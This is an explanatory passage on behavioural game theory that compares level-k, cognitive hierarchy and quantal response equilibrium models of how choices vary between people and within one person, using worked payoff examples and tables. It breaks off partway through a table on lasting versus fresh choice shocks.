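# Variation between people and within one person in strategic choice: what level-k, quantal response, mixture and set-valued models explain

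## Two kinds of variation in how people play games

Behavioural game theory studies how people actually choose when the outcome for each of them depends on what the others do. Most of its evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers play short games for money. In these experiments, people choose differently in the same game, and one person often seems to reason more deeply in some games than in others. Of the best-known models of this variation, level-k models assign each person a fixed number of steps of reasoning, while quantal response equilibrium (QRE) attributes departures from the best choice to random errors that follow the same distribution for all players.

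### Games, beliefs and best replies

A game in matrix form consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing each other's choices. The matrix below comes from a Paris experiment reported in *Beliefs and (In)Stability in Normal-Form Games* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2013). One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

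| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 75, 90 | 27, 31 | 55, 43 |
| Middle | 90, 40 | 28, 35 | 31, 51 |
| Bottom | 63, 42 | 65, 86 | 78, 26 |

A belief is a probability distribution over the other player's actions. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. If ω(b) is the believed probability that the opponent plays b, and Π(a, b) is the payoff from playing a against b, then the expected payoff of a is π(a) = Σ ω(b)Π(a, b), summed over every b. A row player who thinks all three columns are equally likely expects about 52.3 from Top, 49.7 from Middle and 68.7 from Bottom. Bottom is then the best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff given the belief. A row player who is certain of Left should instead choose Middle, which gives a payoff of 90. Bottom is the best reply under every belief that gives Left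 a probability below 57 per cent, so we often can't infer much about a person's belief from their choice.

In a Nash equilibrium, players choose best replies to their beliefs, and their beliefs are correct. Goeree and Louis (2018) set out these two conditions separately in *M Equilibrium*. In the matrix above, Bottom and Centre form an equilibrium. If the column player chooses Centre, the row player gets 65 from Bottom and at most 28 from anything else. If the row player chooses Bottom, the column player gets 86 from Centre and at most 42 from anything else.

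Some games have no equilibrium of this plain kind. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) uses Matching Pennies as the standard case. Two people each show Head or Tail of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ, so whatever they choose, one of them would rather have shown the other side. The solution requires mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over one's own actions. If player 2 shows Head with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 dollars from Head and 1 − 2q from Tail. These are equal only at q = ½, and the same argument applies to player 2. In the only equilibrium, both players show Head half the time.

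The choice simplex is the set of all possible choice frequencies. For three actions, it is a triangle. Each corner represents a population in which everyone takes the same action, and the centre represents one in which each action is chosen a third of the time. The possible beliefs about an opponent with three actions also form a triangle. A point in the choice triangle shows how often a population took each action, but not who took it.

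### Differences between people, changes within a person

Across-subject heterogeneity means lasting differences between people who face the same game. Two people who both choose by tossing a coin may make different choices on a given occasion, but they follow the same rule, so they do not differ in this sense. Within-subject heterogeneity means change in one person's behaviour, either when they play the same game again or from one game to another.

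Hyndman and colleagues divide variation within one person by how much the situation changes. At one end, a person faces the same payoff matrix again and chooses differently, which no feature of the game can explain.

Equivalent games have the same strategic structure but look different. To disguise the matrix above, the experimenters reordered its rows and columns and subtracted 3 from every payoff. The old Bottom row became the new Middle row, so a person who chose Bottom in the original game and Middle in the disguised one made the same choice twice. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that adding a constant to all payoffs changes neither the best replies nor the Nash equilibria. But it can matter to someone who chooses by another rule. Under the ratio rule of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, people choose each action with probability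 proportional to its payoff, so payoffs of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Adding 3 to both payoffs changes the probabilities to 4/9 and 5/9. "Equivalent" therefore means equivalent for people who respond to payoff differences.

Behaviour is harder to compare across strategically different games, because no relabelling turns one into the other. A researcher needs a theory that sorts each game's actions into comparable classes to say that a person did "the same thing" in both. Hyndman and colleagues used level-k, and counted two actions as alike if the same number of reasoning steps leads to them. Any instability they found between games may therefore result partly from changes in how the person reasons and partly from how level-k classifies the actions.

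This variation is different from learning, which is change that comes from experience of how others played or what one earned. In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) show how easily the two are confused. They re-examined an experiment by Barry O'Neill in which pairs of people played one game repeatedly and saw the results. Successive choices were correlated, and several players' choices depended on their opponents' past moves, though play did not approach equilibrium with experience. In such data, a player who switches from one round to the next may simply be responding to the opponent's last move.

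Hyndman and colleagues removed that possibility by withholding all feedback. Their subjects played each of 12 games four times over two days and learned nothing about their opponents' choices or their own earnings until the end. The control is good but not perfect, because people can keep thinking about a game without feedback. The experimenters found no sign of learning when they looked for it directly, but subjects changed their actions slightly less often in later plays of a game, as one would expect if some of them were settling on a view of it.

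### Three populations with the same averages

Suppose 100 people play two different games, each with actions A and B, and in each game 50 of them choose A. At least three quite different populations would produce this result.

In one population people have fixed habits: 50 always choose A and 50 never do.

| Fixed habits | A in game 2 | B in game 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in game 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
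| B in game 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In another, all 100 people toss a fair coin before each choice. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Coin tosses | A in game 2 | B in game 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in game 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| B in game 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Or everyone may switch, with half the people going from A to B and the other half from B to A.

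| Switching | A in game 2 | B in game 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in game 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B in game 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In all three cases, 50 people choose A and 50 choose B in each game. These totals leave one number free, the number n of people who choose A in both games. Another n people choose B in both games, and 50 − n switch in each direction. The correlation between a person's two choices is n/25 − 1, which is 1 for fixed habits, 0 for coin tosses and −1 for switching. The averages are consistent with any n from 0 to 50, so finding n requires data that follow individuals from one game to the other.

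There is a good reason why ordinary game theory doesn't distinguish variation between people from variation within one person. Osborne observes that a population in which a fraction p of people always take an action is equivalent, for a randomly drawn opponent, to one in which everyone takes it with probability p. The opponent faces the action with probability p either way. The distinction matters when forecasting what a particular person will do next.

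Even the joint table can mislead. The coin-toss table would also arise if nobody randomised and 25 people had a settled habit of choosing A in both games, 25 of choosing A in the first and B in the second, and so on through the four combinations. To tell these populations apart, a researcher has to give people the same game twice, because those with settled habits always repeat their choice, while coin-tossers do so half the time. Intermediate tables are harder to interpret. An n of about 37 fits a population in which half the people have fixed habits and half toss coins, and it fits equally well one in which everybody chooses their favourite action 85 per cent of the time. Ten choices per person would separate these, since about half of the first population would never vary, compared with a fifth of the second.

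Observed rates of repetition also need a baseline of this sort. In the experiment by Hyndman and colleagues, subjects repeated the same type of action 66.2 per cent of the time when they met the same or an equivalent game again, and 49.5 per cent of the time between consecutive different games. In games where one and two steps of reasoning lead to different actions, subjects chose the one-step action about 52 per cent of the time, the two-step action 36 per cent and the remaining action 13 per cent. Because some types of action are more popular than others, people drawing independently from those frequencies would repeat themselves roughly 42 per cent of the time, not one third. Compared with that baseline, the 49.5 per cent figure suggests little consistency between different games.

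A person's reasoning can also be more stable across games than their choices are. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same people played two games. In the beauty contest, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. In the 11–20 game, they request a sum of money and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than their opponent. The choices people suggested in the two games were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.020), but the messages in which they explained those suggestions showed some stability in depth of reasoning.

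Few data sets could settle these questions. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses records from MobLab, an online platform where instructors run games with their classes. The records cover 78,657 people and 119,147 choices, but only 1,734 people, about 2 per cent, played five or more of the ten game roles. The records include at most one choice per person in each game, so even this large collection cannot separate a person's random variation within a game from change between games.

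### Permitting, fitting and predicting

A model can permit, fit or predict a pattern in the data. It permits the pattern if some setting of its parameters would produce it. It fits the pattern if a researcher can find that setting after seeing the data. It predicts the pattern if the researcher fixes the parameters beforehand and the pattern then appears in a new game or a new person.

In one model, each person has a probability p of choosing A, which is the same in both games, and the two choices are independent. The expected number of people, out of 100, who choose A twice is 100 times the average of p². If half of all choices are A, this equals 25 plus 100 times the variance of p, so it is at least 25. The model therefore permits fixed habits and coin tosses but rules out everyone switching between games. If each person's p could change freely between games, the model would permit every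 table. If 40 people choose A twice, a researcher can fit the table exactly by setting the variance at 0.15, but this fit is not yet a prediction. Applied to a new person from the same population, the same variance predicts that someone who chose A in game 1 will choose A in game 2 with probability 0.8.

Published work on games often does no more than fit models to data. In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) object that researchers choose the error function of a QRE, or the mix of types in a level-k model, after collecting the data, and then present the best-fitting version as if it had been a precise prediction made in advance. Their objection concerns how many unreported alternatives that version was chosen from.

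Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure that size in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* They generate artificial data sets at random and find the model's best fit to each. They then divide the remaining error by the error of a naive guess, such as equal frequencies for all actions, and call the average of these ratios the model's restrictiveness. A score of 0 means that the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means that it does no better than the naive guess. They applied this measure to the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, a one-parameter relative of level-k, using 466 games with three actions per player. The model fitted most artificial data badly and real data much better, as one would hope of a model that captures real regularities in play. Counting parameters is a poor substitute for measuring restrictiveness, since a three-parameter version of prospect theory, a model of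 choice between lotteries, fitted most artificial data quite well.

The companion measure is completeness. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, defines it as

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error),

the share of the possible improvement on the naive guess that the model delivers. The two measures can come apart: *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) finds that economic models and AI procedures with similar completeness differ substantially in how much they rule out. For matrix games, though, Fudenberg and colleagues score models on the frequencies of choice in a whole population, game by game. A model could do splendidly on both measures and still leave n wide open.

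A model's predictions have to be tested on data that were not used to fit it, and the result depends on which data the researcher holds back. Liang describes a simple model that predicted choices in existing laboratory games very well by assuming that people best-reply to an opponent who plays every action equally often. Liang and Drew Fudenberg then used an algorithm to find games where the model was likely to fail, and it predicted poorly when people played them. Its earlier success had depended on which games experimenters chose. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tests how well models of lottery valuations predict in new settings. Flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted better than the economic models when training and test data came from the same setting, but worse when the setting changed.

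Leaving some people out entirely when fitting a model tests whether it describes the population correctly, and leaving out whole games tests whether it generalises to new games. A claim about individual character needs a stricter test, in which the model predicts what a person whose earlier choices are known will do in a game that the person has not played and that was not used to fit the model. If the person's choice in game 1 is unknown, fixed habits, coin tosses and switching all predict an even chance of A in game 2. If the person chose A in game 1, they predict a 100, 50 and 0 per cent chance of A respectively.

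## Level-k models and fixed depth of reasoning

Level-k models explain why people choose differently in the same game by assuming that they stop reasoning at different points. The reasoning starts from level-0, an imagined player who ignores what the others will do. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0, a level-2 player the best reply to level-1, and so on. In the simplest version, each person keeps the same level in every game.

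### From the guessing game to matrix games

Nagel (1995) applied this idea to the beauty contest in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to p times the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks. If p is below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Nagel assumed instead that people start from 50, which is the average of random choices and a number that stands out. Someone who expects an average of 50 chooses 50p. Someone who expects the others to reason like that chooses 50p², and someone who takes n steps chooses 50pⁿ. With p = 2/3, the first three steps give 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

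In the first round, nobody chose 0 in the sessions with p = 1/2 or p = 2/3, and almost half of the choices were close to those implied by one or two steps of reasoning. For p = 2/3, choices between 30 and 37 counted as close to one step, and choices between 20 and 25 as close to two. At most a tenth of the choices corresponded to three or more steps.

Nagel's data also give evidence about where players start their reasoning. A player could start at 100 instead of 50 and rule numbers out, because two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, and if nobody chooses above 66.7, it can never exceed 44.4. When p is 1/2, the two kinds of reasoning are hard to tell apart, because 25 is one step from 50 and two steps from 100. Nagel could separate them with p = 2/3, because neither 66.7 nor 44.4 is a step down from 50. Nagel also ran sessions with p = 4/3, where a player cannot rule out any number,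 yet the median first choice was 66, almost exactly one step up from 50.

The groups played four rounds and saw the results of each. Choices fell over time when p was below 1, but people did not seem to reason more deeply. Experience changed their starting point, and two steps from the previous round's average remained the most common depth. This is one reason researchers use level-k mainly for people's first responses to a game, as Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri do in their survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*.

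Matrix games have no number like 50 to start from, so level-0 usually chooses every action with equal probability. In the Paris game from the previous section, this gives the following choices:

| | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | Bottom | Left |
| Level-2 | Middle | Centre |
| Level-3 | Bottom | Right |
| Level-4 and above | Bottom | Centre |

The level-2 row player chooses Middle because it is the best reply to Left, the choice of a level-1 column player. At level 4 and above, both players choose their equilibrium actions. A row player who chooses Bottom may therefore have taken one step of reasoning, or three or more, or may simply be playing the equilibrium.

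In many games, players who reason differently would choose the same action. *The Experiments*, which describes two data sets from 1994 and 1997, reports that level-1, level-2 and equilibrium players would choose different actions in only five of the 15 games in the first set. For the second set, the experimenters picked 24 games in which all three would choose different actions.

*Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994) tested the model on ten games with three actions per player. According to *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014), roughly a quarter of the people were level-1, half were level-2, a quarter played the equilibrium, and almost nobody was level-0. Level-0 players may thus exist mostly in the beliefs of level-1 players. *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) added a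 "worldly" type, who knows that the simpler types exist, and a type with fully correct expectations. The data supported the family of limited reasoners and rejected the type with correct expectations.

People who plan their play in advance also use the chain of best replies, but only selectively. In *How to Play 3x3 Games*, participants wrote complete strategies for playing any game with three actions per player, and the strategies then met in tournaments. For games without an equilibrium in plain actions, participants typically relied on the best reply to random play or on one of the next two replies in the chain. When a game had such equilibria, the strategies led to one of them in 51 per cent of cases in the first tournament and 74 per cent in the last.

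### Cognitive hierarchy

A level-2 player believes that everyone else is level-1, although the population contains other levels too. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, relaxed this belief. In their model, players still think that they reason further than everyone else, but they expect to meet a mix of all the lower levels. The proportion of people at level k follows the Poisson distribution,

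f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below, and believes that an opponent is at level h with probability f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)].

Under this formula, the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) equals τ/k, so it falls with each further step. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, an earlier paper on the same model, derives the formula by assuming that working memory limits each extra step more tightly. Georganas and colleagues describe an experiment by Giovanna Devetag and Massimo Warglien in which 67 people played against a computer that always chose the equilibrium action. Those who could recall longer strings of digits found the best reply more often. This is some evidence that memory plays a role, but it is not evidence for the exact ratio τ/k. Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005) tested the formula more directly,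 partly by comparing it with an unrestricted distribution of levels, and concluded in its favour.

Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits many games. At that average, about 22 per cent of people are level-0, 33 per cent level-1, 25 per cent level-2, 13 per cent level-3 and 7 per cent higher. A level-2 player then expects to meet a level-0 player with probability 0.4 and a level-1 player with probability 0.6. In a large beauty contest with p = 2/3, this player expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 26.7, while the level-2 player of the simple model guesses 22.2.

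| | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Level-2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Level-3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the higher levels all expect some players to choose at random, so their choices are similar and the levels are harder to tell apart. For the same reason, "level-2" can mean different behaviour in this model than in the level-k model.

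### Assigning a level to a person

People rarely match one level's predictions in every game, so researchers add errors to the model and look for the level that makes a person's choices most probable. This is the method of maximum likelihood. Georganas and colleagues use a version that allows for two kinds of imprecision. With probability ε, a level-k player chooses exactly the predicted action. Any other action s has likelihood

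(1 − ε) × exp(λπₖ(s)) / Σ exp(λπₖ(s′)),

where πₖ(s) is the expected payoff of s given a level-k player's belief and the sum runs over all actions. The precision parameter λ measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and the more λ rises, the more the errors concentrate on actions that are nearly as good as the best one. The researcher multiplies the likelihoods of a person's choices across games, finds the λ and ε that make this product as large as possible for each level, and assigns the person to the level with the largest product.

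A simpler error rule shows the limits of such an assignment. Suppose a person of any level takes the predicted action with probability 0.7 and each of two other actions with probability 0.15. In four games, someone takes the level-1 action three times and the level-2 action once. The likelihood is 0.7³ × 0.15 ≈ 0.051 for level-1 and 0.7 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.0024 for level-2. If these are the only two possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this person is level-1 is about 96 per cent. Yet the person may have reasoned one step further in the game where they took the level-2 action. The calculation excludes that possibility because it assumes that each person has the same level in every game.

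In both of Stahl and Wilson's studies, many people belonged to their most likely type with a probability above 90 per cent. This shows that one type fits each of these people much better than the other types on the list, but it doesn't establish that they reason at a constant level.

The form of the errors also affects which level a person is assigned. In a 2012 draft of their paper, Georganas and colleagues explain why the usual logistic errors favour level-1. In one of their guessing games, for example, you choose a number from 100 to 500 and try to match half of your opponent's number, which can be from 100 to 900. You earn $15 minus 5.5 cents for each unit you miss by, up to 200 units, after which the payment falls more slowly.

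A level-1 player thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose any number from 100 to 900, and guesses 250. Missing this guess by 50 costs only about 19 cents on average, because the new guess is further from some of the opponent's possible choices but closer to others. A level-2 player expects the opponent to choose 390 and guesses 195. Because this player expects a single number, missing by 50 costs 2.75 dollars. If λ is 1 and payoffs are in dollars, the likelihood 50 units away is 83 per cent of its peak for level-1 but 6 per cent for level-2. The level-2 likelihood has a tall, narrow peak and the level-1 likelihood a low, wide one, so most guesses that are not close to a narrow peak fit level-1 better.

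Estimating λ separately for each level lets the level-2 curve flatten too, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In this game, a guess halfway between 195 and 250 still counts as level-1. According to the draft, a researcher who fits the model to randomly generated data will typically find that level-1 is the most common type. The frequent finding that most people are level-1 could therefore come partly from the statistical method.

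A second distortion favours the equilibrium type, whose predicted guess often lies at the end of the permitted range. Errors can then go in only one direction, which nearly doubles the likelihood of guesses close to the prediction. These distortions matter most when exact matches are rare. In the guessing games of Georganas and colleagues, only 14 per cent of guesses matched any level's prediction after rounding, and the assumption about errors determined the level assigned to the rest.

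Classification tends to undercount level-0 players, because some random choices happen to look like those of a higher level, and every higher-level model can fit random play with λ close to zero. *Application*, a textbook chapter on estimating level-k models, suggests fitting the model once for each possible level and then averaging over the levels, instead of giving each person one label. This at least preserves the uncertainty about a person who fits two levels almost equally well.

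### How a free mix of levels can fit anything

A level-k model can be too flexible to test, even with perfect information about payoffs and no errors. Goeree and García-Pola illustrate this with a symmetric game in which each player chooses A or B. The table shows your payoffs.

| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 0 | 2 |
| You choose B | 1 | 0 |

A earns 1 on average against random play and B earns 0.5, so level-1 players choose A. The best reply to A is B, so level-2 players choose B. Level-3 players choose A again, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. If 37 per cent of people choose A, a population of 37 per cent level-1 and 63 per cent level-2 players fits perfectly. A mix of these two levels can fit any other frequency from 0 to 100 per cent in the same way.

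A Poisson distribution of levels removes most of this freedom. Half of the level-0 players choose A, as do all players at odd levels, so the frequency of A is

½e^(−τ) + ½(1 − e^(−2τ)) = ½(1 + x − x²), where x = e^(−τ).

This equals 1/2 when τ is 0 and approaches 1/2 again as τ grows. Its maximum is 5/8, at x = 1/2, where τ is about 0.69. Poisson levels allow only frequencies between 1/2 and 5/8, so any frequency clearly outside that range is evidence against the model. The range excludes the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A two-thirds of the time.

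But the narrow range comes from an assumption about the population, and it doesn't show whether a given person's level is stable. To test that, researchers have to observe the same person in a second game.

### What a second game adds

In one of the "undercutting games" that Georganas and colleagues designed, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins 10 dollars from the other by choosing 4 when the other chooses a number above 4, or by choosing exactly one less than the other when the other chooses 4 or below. In a few other cases a player loses 11 dollars, which leaves both choosing 1 as the only equilibrium. The game separates the levels because level-1 chooses 4, level-2 chooses 3, level-3 chooses 2, and all higher levels choose 1.

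Suppose 100 people play this game, and 50 choose 4 while the other 50 choose 3. If each person's level is constant across games and nobody makes errors, the first 50 are level-1 and the rest are level-2. In the A/B game, the 50 people who chose 4 should then choose A, and nobody else should. If the 50 people who choose A are instead those who chose 3, the totals match the model's prediction but the prediction for every individual is wrong. Adjusting the mix of levels cannot correct this, because the choices in the first game already determine the mix.

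A player whose level stays constant can still change actions between games, as when a level-2 player moves from 3 to B. But a player above level-0 who meets the same game again should repeat their choice, unless several replies are equally good or the player makes an error. Goeree and García-Pola therefore conclude that fixed levels can account for differences between people but not for changes within one person.

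Georganas and colleagues give a formal model in which a person's level can vary. Each person i has a capacity cᵢ(g), the largest number of steps the person can manage in game g. The person uses level kᵢ(g, t), where t is a signal about the opponent, such as the information that the opponent did well in a quiz. This level can be lower than the capacity but never higher. Someone able to think three steps ahead should take only one step against an opponent who chooses at random. A low level may therefore reflect a low opinion of the opponent rather than a lack of ability. A single choice doesn't reveal capacity, because people with capacities of 2, 3 and 4 who all use level-2 have the same beliefs and make the same choice.

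If the function kᵢ can take any form, knowing that Ann was level-2 in one game reveals nothing about her level in the next. All that remains is the prediction that everyone will choose an action belonging to some level or to the equilibrium. Even this disappears if the researcher may choose level-0 freely, since a level-0 player who copies the observed frequencies fits any data. To predict individual behaviour, the model needs restrictions on kᵢ. Georganas and colleagues list five, shown here with a pattern that would violate each:

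| Restriction | Formal condition | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant level | kᵢ(g, t) = kᵢ(g′, t′) for every person and all games and signals | Ann uses level-1 against a weak opponent and level-2 against a strong one |
| Constant across games | kᵢ(g, t) = kᵢ(g′, t) for every person, all games and each signal | Against similar opponents, Ann uses level-1 in one game and level-2 in another |
| Constant ordering of people | If kᵢ(g, t) ≥ kⱼ(g, t) for some g and t, then kᵢ(g′, t′) ≥ kⱼ(g′, t′) for all g′ and t′ | Ann is above Bob in one game and below him in another |
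| Response to signals | For every person and game, some t and t′ give kᵢ(g, t) > kᵢ(g, t′) | Ann uses the same level against every opponent |
| Consistent ordering of games | For each t, if kᵢ(g, t) ≥ kᵢ(g′, t) for one person, then kⱼ(g, t) ≥ kⱼ(g′, t) for everybody | Between two games, Ann's level rises while Bob's falls |

The restrictions cannot all hold at once. For example, a fully constant level rules out any response to signals but implies the other three restrictions. A level that is constant across games can still change with the opponent. The ordering of people may then change too, if Ann adjusts to strong opponents more than Bob does.

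The two ordering restrictions do not predict a person's exact level, but they still allow some predictions. If people keep their order and Ann's level was above Bob's in one game, it should not be below his in the next. If games keep their order, one game is harder than another for everyone, so a person who used level 2 in the easier game should use level 2 or lower in the harder one. Because both conditions are written with "at least as high as", two people who tie in one game must tie in all of them, and if one person uses the same level in two games, everyone must. A test that counts only strict reversals, where Ann and Bob change places, is less strict.

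According to Georganas and colleagues, the level-k model can be useful even if people's levels change between games, as long as the changes are predictable. A population can also be predictable when its members are not. Georganas and colleagues report that Camerer and colleagues lost little accuracy by using one value of τ for all their games, but that Camerer and colleagues did not check whether individuals kept their levels. When Georganas and colleagues tested individuals, levels carried over within one family of games but not between families.

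### The limits of a single starting belief

Fixed levels also imply that a population should make the same choices in any two games with the same chain of best replies, starting from the best reply to random play. But games with the same chain can differ in the range of beliefs for which each action is the best reply. In the A/B game above, A is the best reply as long as the opponent chooses A less than two-thirds of the time. If the payoff of 2 falls to 1.1, A is still the best reply to random play and B is still the best reply to A, so the predicted action at each level doesn't change. Yet A is now the best reply only if the opponent chooses A less than 52 per cent of the time, so someone who puts that probability at 60 per cent should switch from A to B.

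Goeree and García-Pola tested this prediction with two games, G2 and G3, each with three players and the actions R, B and Y. In both games, level-1 chooses Y and all higher levels choose B. Y is the best reply to a much larger range of beliefs in G2 than in G3. They also asked people how likely they thought each action was.

| | Average belief in R, B, Y (%) | Actual choices of R, B, Y (%) |
|---|---|---|
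| G2 | 25, 40, 35 | 20, 50, 30 |
| G3 | 22, 46, 32 | 7, 66, 27 |

The beliefs did not differ significantly between the games (p > 0.6), but the choices did (p < 0.001). A level-k model without errors can fit either game alone. Only level-0 players choose R, and they choose all three actions equally often, so fitting G2 requires 60 per cent of players to be at level 0, 10 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at higher levels. Fitting G3 requires 21, 20 and 59 per cent respectively, so no single mix of levels can produce both sets of choices.

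The result is less clear as a test of how people first approach a game, because each game's 270 choices came from 15 rounds in which people saw what their opponents had done. Some of the difference may therefore reflect learning. The result also doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation based on the range of beliefs, which predicts many more Y choices in G2. The frequency of Y hardly changed, and the main difference was that people chose R more often and B less.

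Other versions of the model do not predict identical play. With τ = 1.5, a level-3 player in the cognitive hierarchy model expects the opponent in the A/B game to choose A about 55 per cent of the time, and so chooses A when the payoff is 2 but B when it is 1.1. Logistic errors have a similar effect, because the advantage of A over B for a level-1 player shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, and smaller advantages lead to more errors. In that case, the change in play comes entirely from the size of the payoff differences rather than from the levels.

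## Quantal response equilibrium and common noise

A level-k player with logistic errors makes mistakes but expects the opponent to make none. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), all players make mistakes and know how often the others make them. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) took a statistical model of individual choice and added the condition that players' beliefs are correct.

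### Noisy replies to correct beliefs

The response rule comes from experiments on perception. People who have to pick the brighter of two lights rarely go wrong when the difference is large, but do little better than guessing when it is tiny. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe this by adding a random shock to the true brightness of each light and assuming that people pick the light that then seems brighter. In a game, expected payoff takes the place of brightness, and a player chooses the action a for which π(a) + ε(a) is largest, where ε(a) is the shock. If the shocks are independent draws from one extreme-value distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of choosing a is

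P(a) = exp(λπ(a)) / Σ exp(λπ(b)),

summed over every action b. This is the logit response, which the previous section used for the errors of level-k players. A high λ means that the shocks are small. With two actions whose payoffs differ by x, a player picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λx)). If λ is 3 and payoffs are in dollars, that is 95 per cent for a difference of one dollar and 57 per cent for a difference of ten cents. The value of λ depends on the unit: the same behaviour has a λ of 0.03 if payoffs are in cents.

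The A/B game from the previous section shows how the equilibrium works. A pays 2 if the opponent chooses B, B pays 1 if the opponent chooses A, and everything else pays 0. If the opponent chooses A with probability p, the expected payoffs are 2(1 − p) for A and p for B, so A's advantage is 2 − 3p. A symmetric QRE is a value of p that solves

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2 − 3p))).

The p on the right of the equation is the probability with which players expect each other to choose A, and the p on the left is the probability with which they do choose it. With λ = 1, players who expect A half the time choose it 62 per cent of the time, so their belief is wrong. If they expected 62 per cent, they would choose A only 53 per cent of the time. Belief and behaviour agree only at 57.1 per cent, because a higher p on the right always makes A less attractive.

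| λ | Frequency of A in the symmetric QRE (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 57.1 |
| 2 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 63.1 |
| 10 | 64.7 |
| Approaching infinity | 66.7 |

As λ rises, play moves from uniformly random choice to the mixed Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit QRE always approaches Nash equilibria as the noise disappears, though some games have Nash equilibria that it never approaches.

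All players in this equilibrium have the same choice probabilities because they face the same payoffs, share one λ and hold the same belief. Their beliefs are the same because each must match the one true frequency. With λ = 2, the A/B game also has an asymmetric solution, in which one player chooses A about 96 per cent of the time and the other about 15 per cent. Goeree and García-Pola exclude such solutions in their own games because people who keep meeting new opponents have practically no way of agreeing on who plays which role.

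### What the model implies for one person

The definition of QRE covers a single play of a game, so predicting one person's choices over time requires a further assumption about the shocks. In the perception experiments, the same person may answer differently when the same two lights appear again, which suggests that each decision involves a new shock. If so, a player in the A/B game with λ = 1 repeats their earlier choice with probability 0.571² + 0.429², or 51 per cent.

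Goeree and García-Pola's claim that QRE cannot explain within-subject heterogeneity is too strong, because QRE rules out only some kinds of it. If every decision brings a new shock, QRE predicts that a person's choices will vary when they play the same game again, and by how much. It also predicts change between games, since new payoffs lead to new choice probabilities.

A common λ rules out lasting differences between people. Suppose 100 people play the A/B game ten times without feedback and λ is 1. Most should choose A between four and seven times, and the expected number who choose it all ten times is 0.4. If ten people did so, a common λ could not be right.

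It also rules out any link between a person's choices beyond what the payoffs imply. Once we know how often the population chooses A in each of two games, Ann's choice in one game doesn't help us predict her choice in the other. If the frequencies are p₁ and p₂, we expect 100p₁p₂ of 100 people to choose A in both games. When both frequencies are one half, this gives 25, as in the coin-toss table from the first section. A new game can make everybody more likely to choose A, but it can't make Ann more likely to choose it and Bob less likely.

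Finally, players in a QRE cannot hold different beliefs. Goeree and Louis stress that this is true even if players have different λs, and that QRE depends on exact beliefs where Nash equilibrium may not. In their example, D pays the row player 3 more than U if the column player chooses L, and 1 more if the column player chooses R. D is therefore the best reply to any belief, so a row player with mistaken beliefs still makes the Nash choice. R pays the column player 1 more than L if the row player chooses U, and 3 more if the row player chooses D. With λ = 1 for both, the column player chooses L about 7 per cent of the time in the logit QRE and the row player chooses U about 24 per cent of the time. A row player who thought L and R equally likely would choose U only 12 per cent of the time. Real people may well make such mistakes about each other, but QRE rules them out.

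Researchers can drop the common λ while keeping the rest, as Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer do in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*.

### Shocks as lasting tastes

The shocks can also represent lasting differences between people, such as the differences in risk aversion, envy and altruism that Goeree and colleagues mention. In a single play of the A/B game with λ = 1, 57 per cent of people choose A whether the shocks last or are drawn anew for each play. But the share of people who repeat their choice in a second play rises from 51 per cent with new shocks to 100 per cent with lasting ones.

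The two readings also differ across games. If the payoff of 2 in the A/B game falls to 1.1, the frequency of A in the logit QRE with λ = 1 falls from 57.1 to 50.8 per cent. Out of 100 people who play both games, we should expect:

| | New shock each time | Same taste in both games |
|---|---|---|
| A in both | 29 | 51 |
| A, then B | 28 | 6 |
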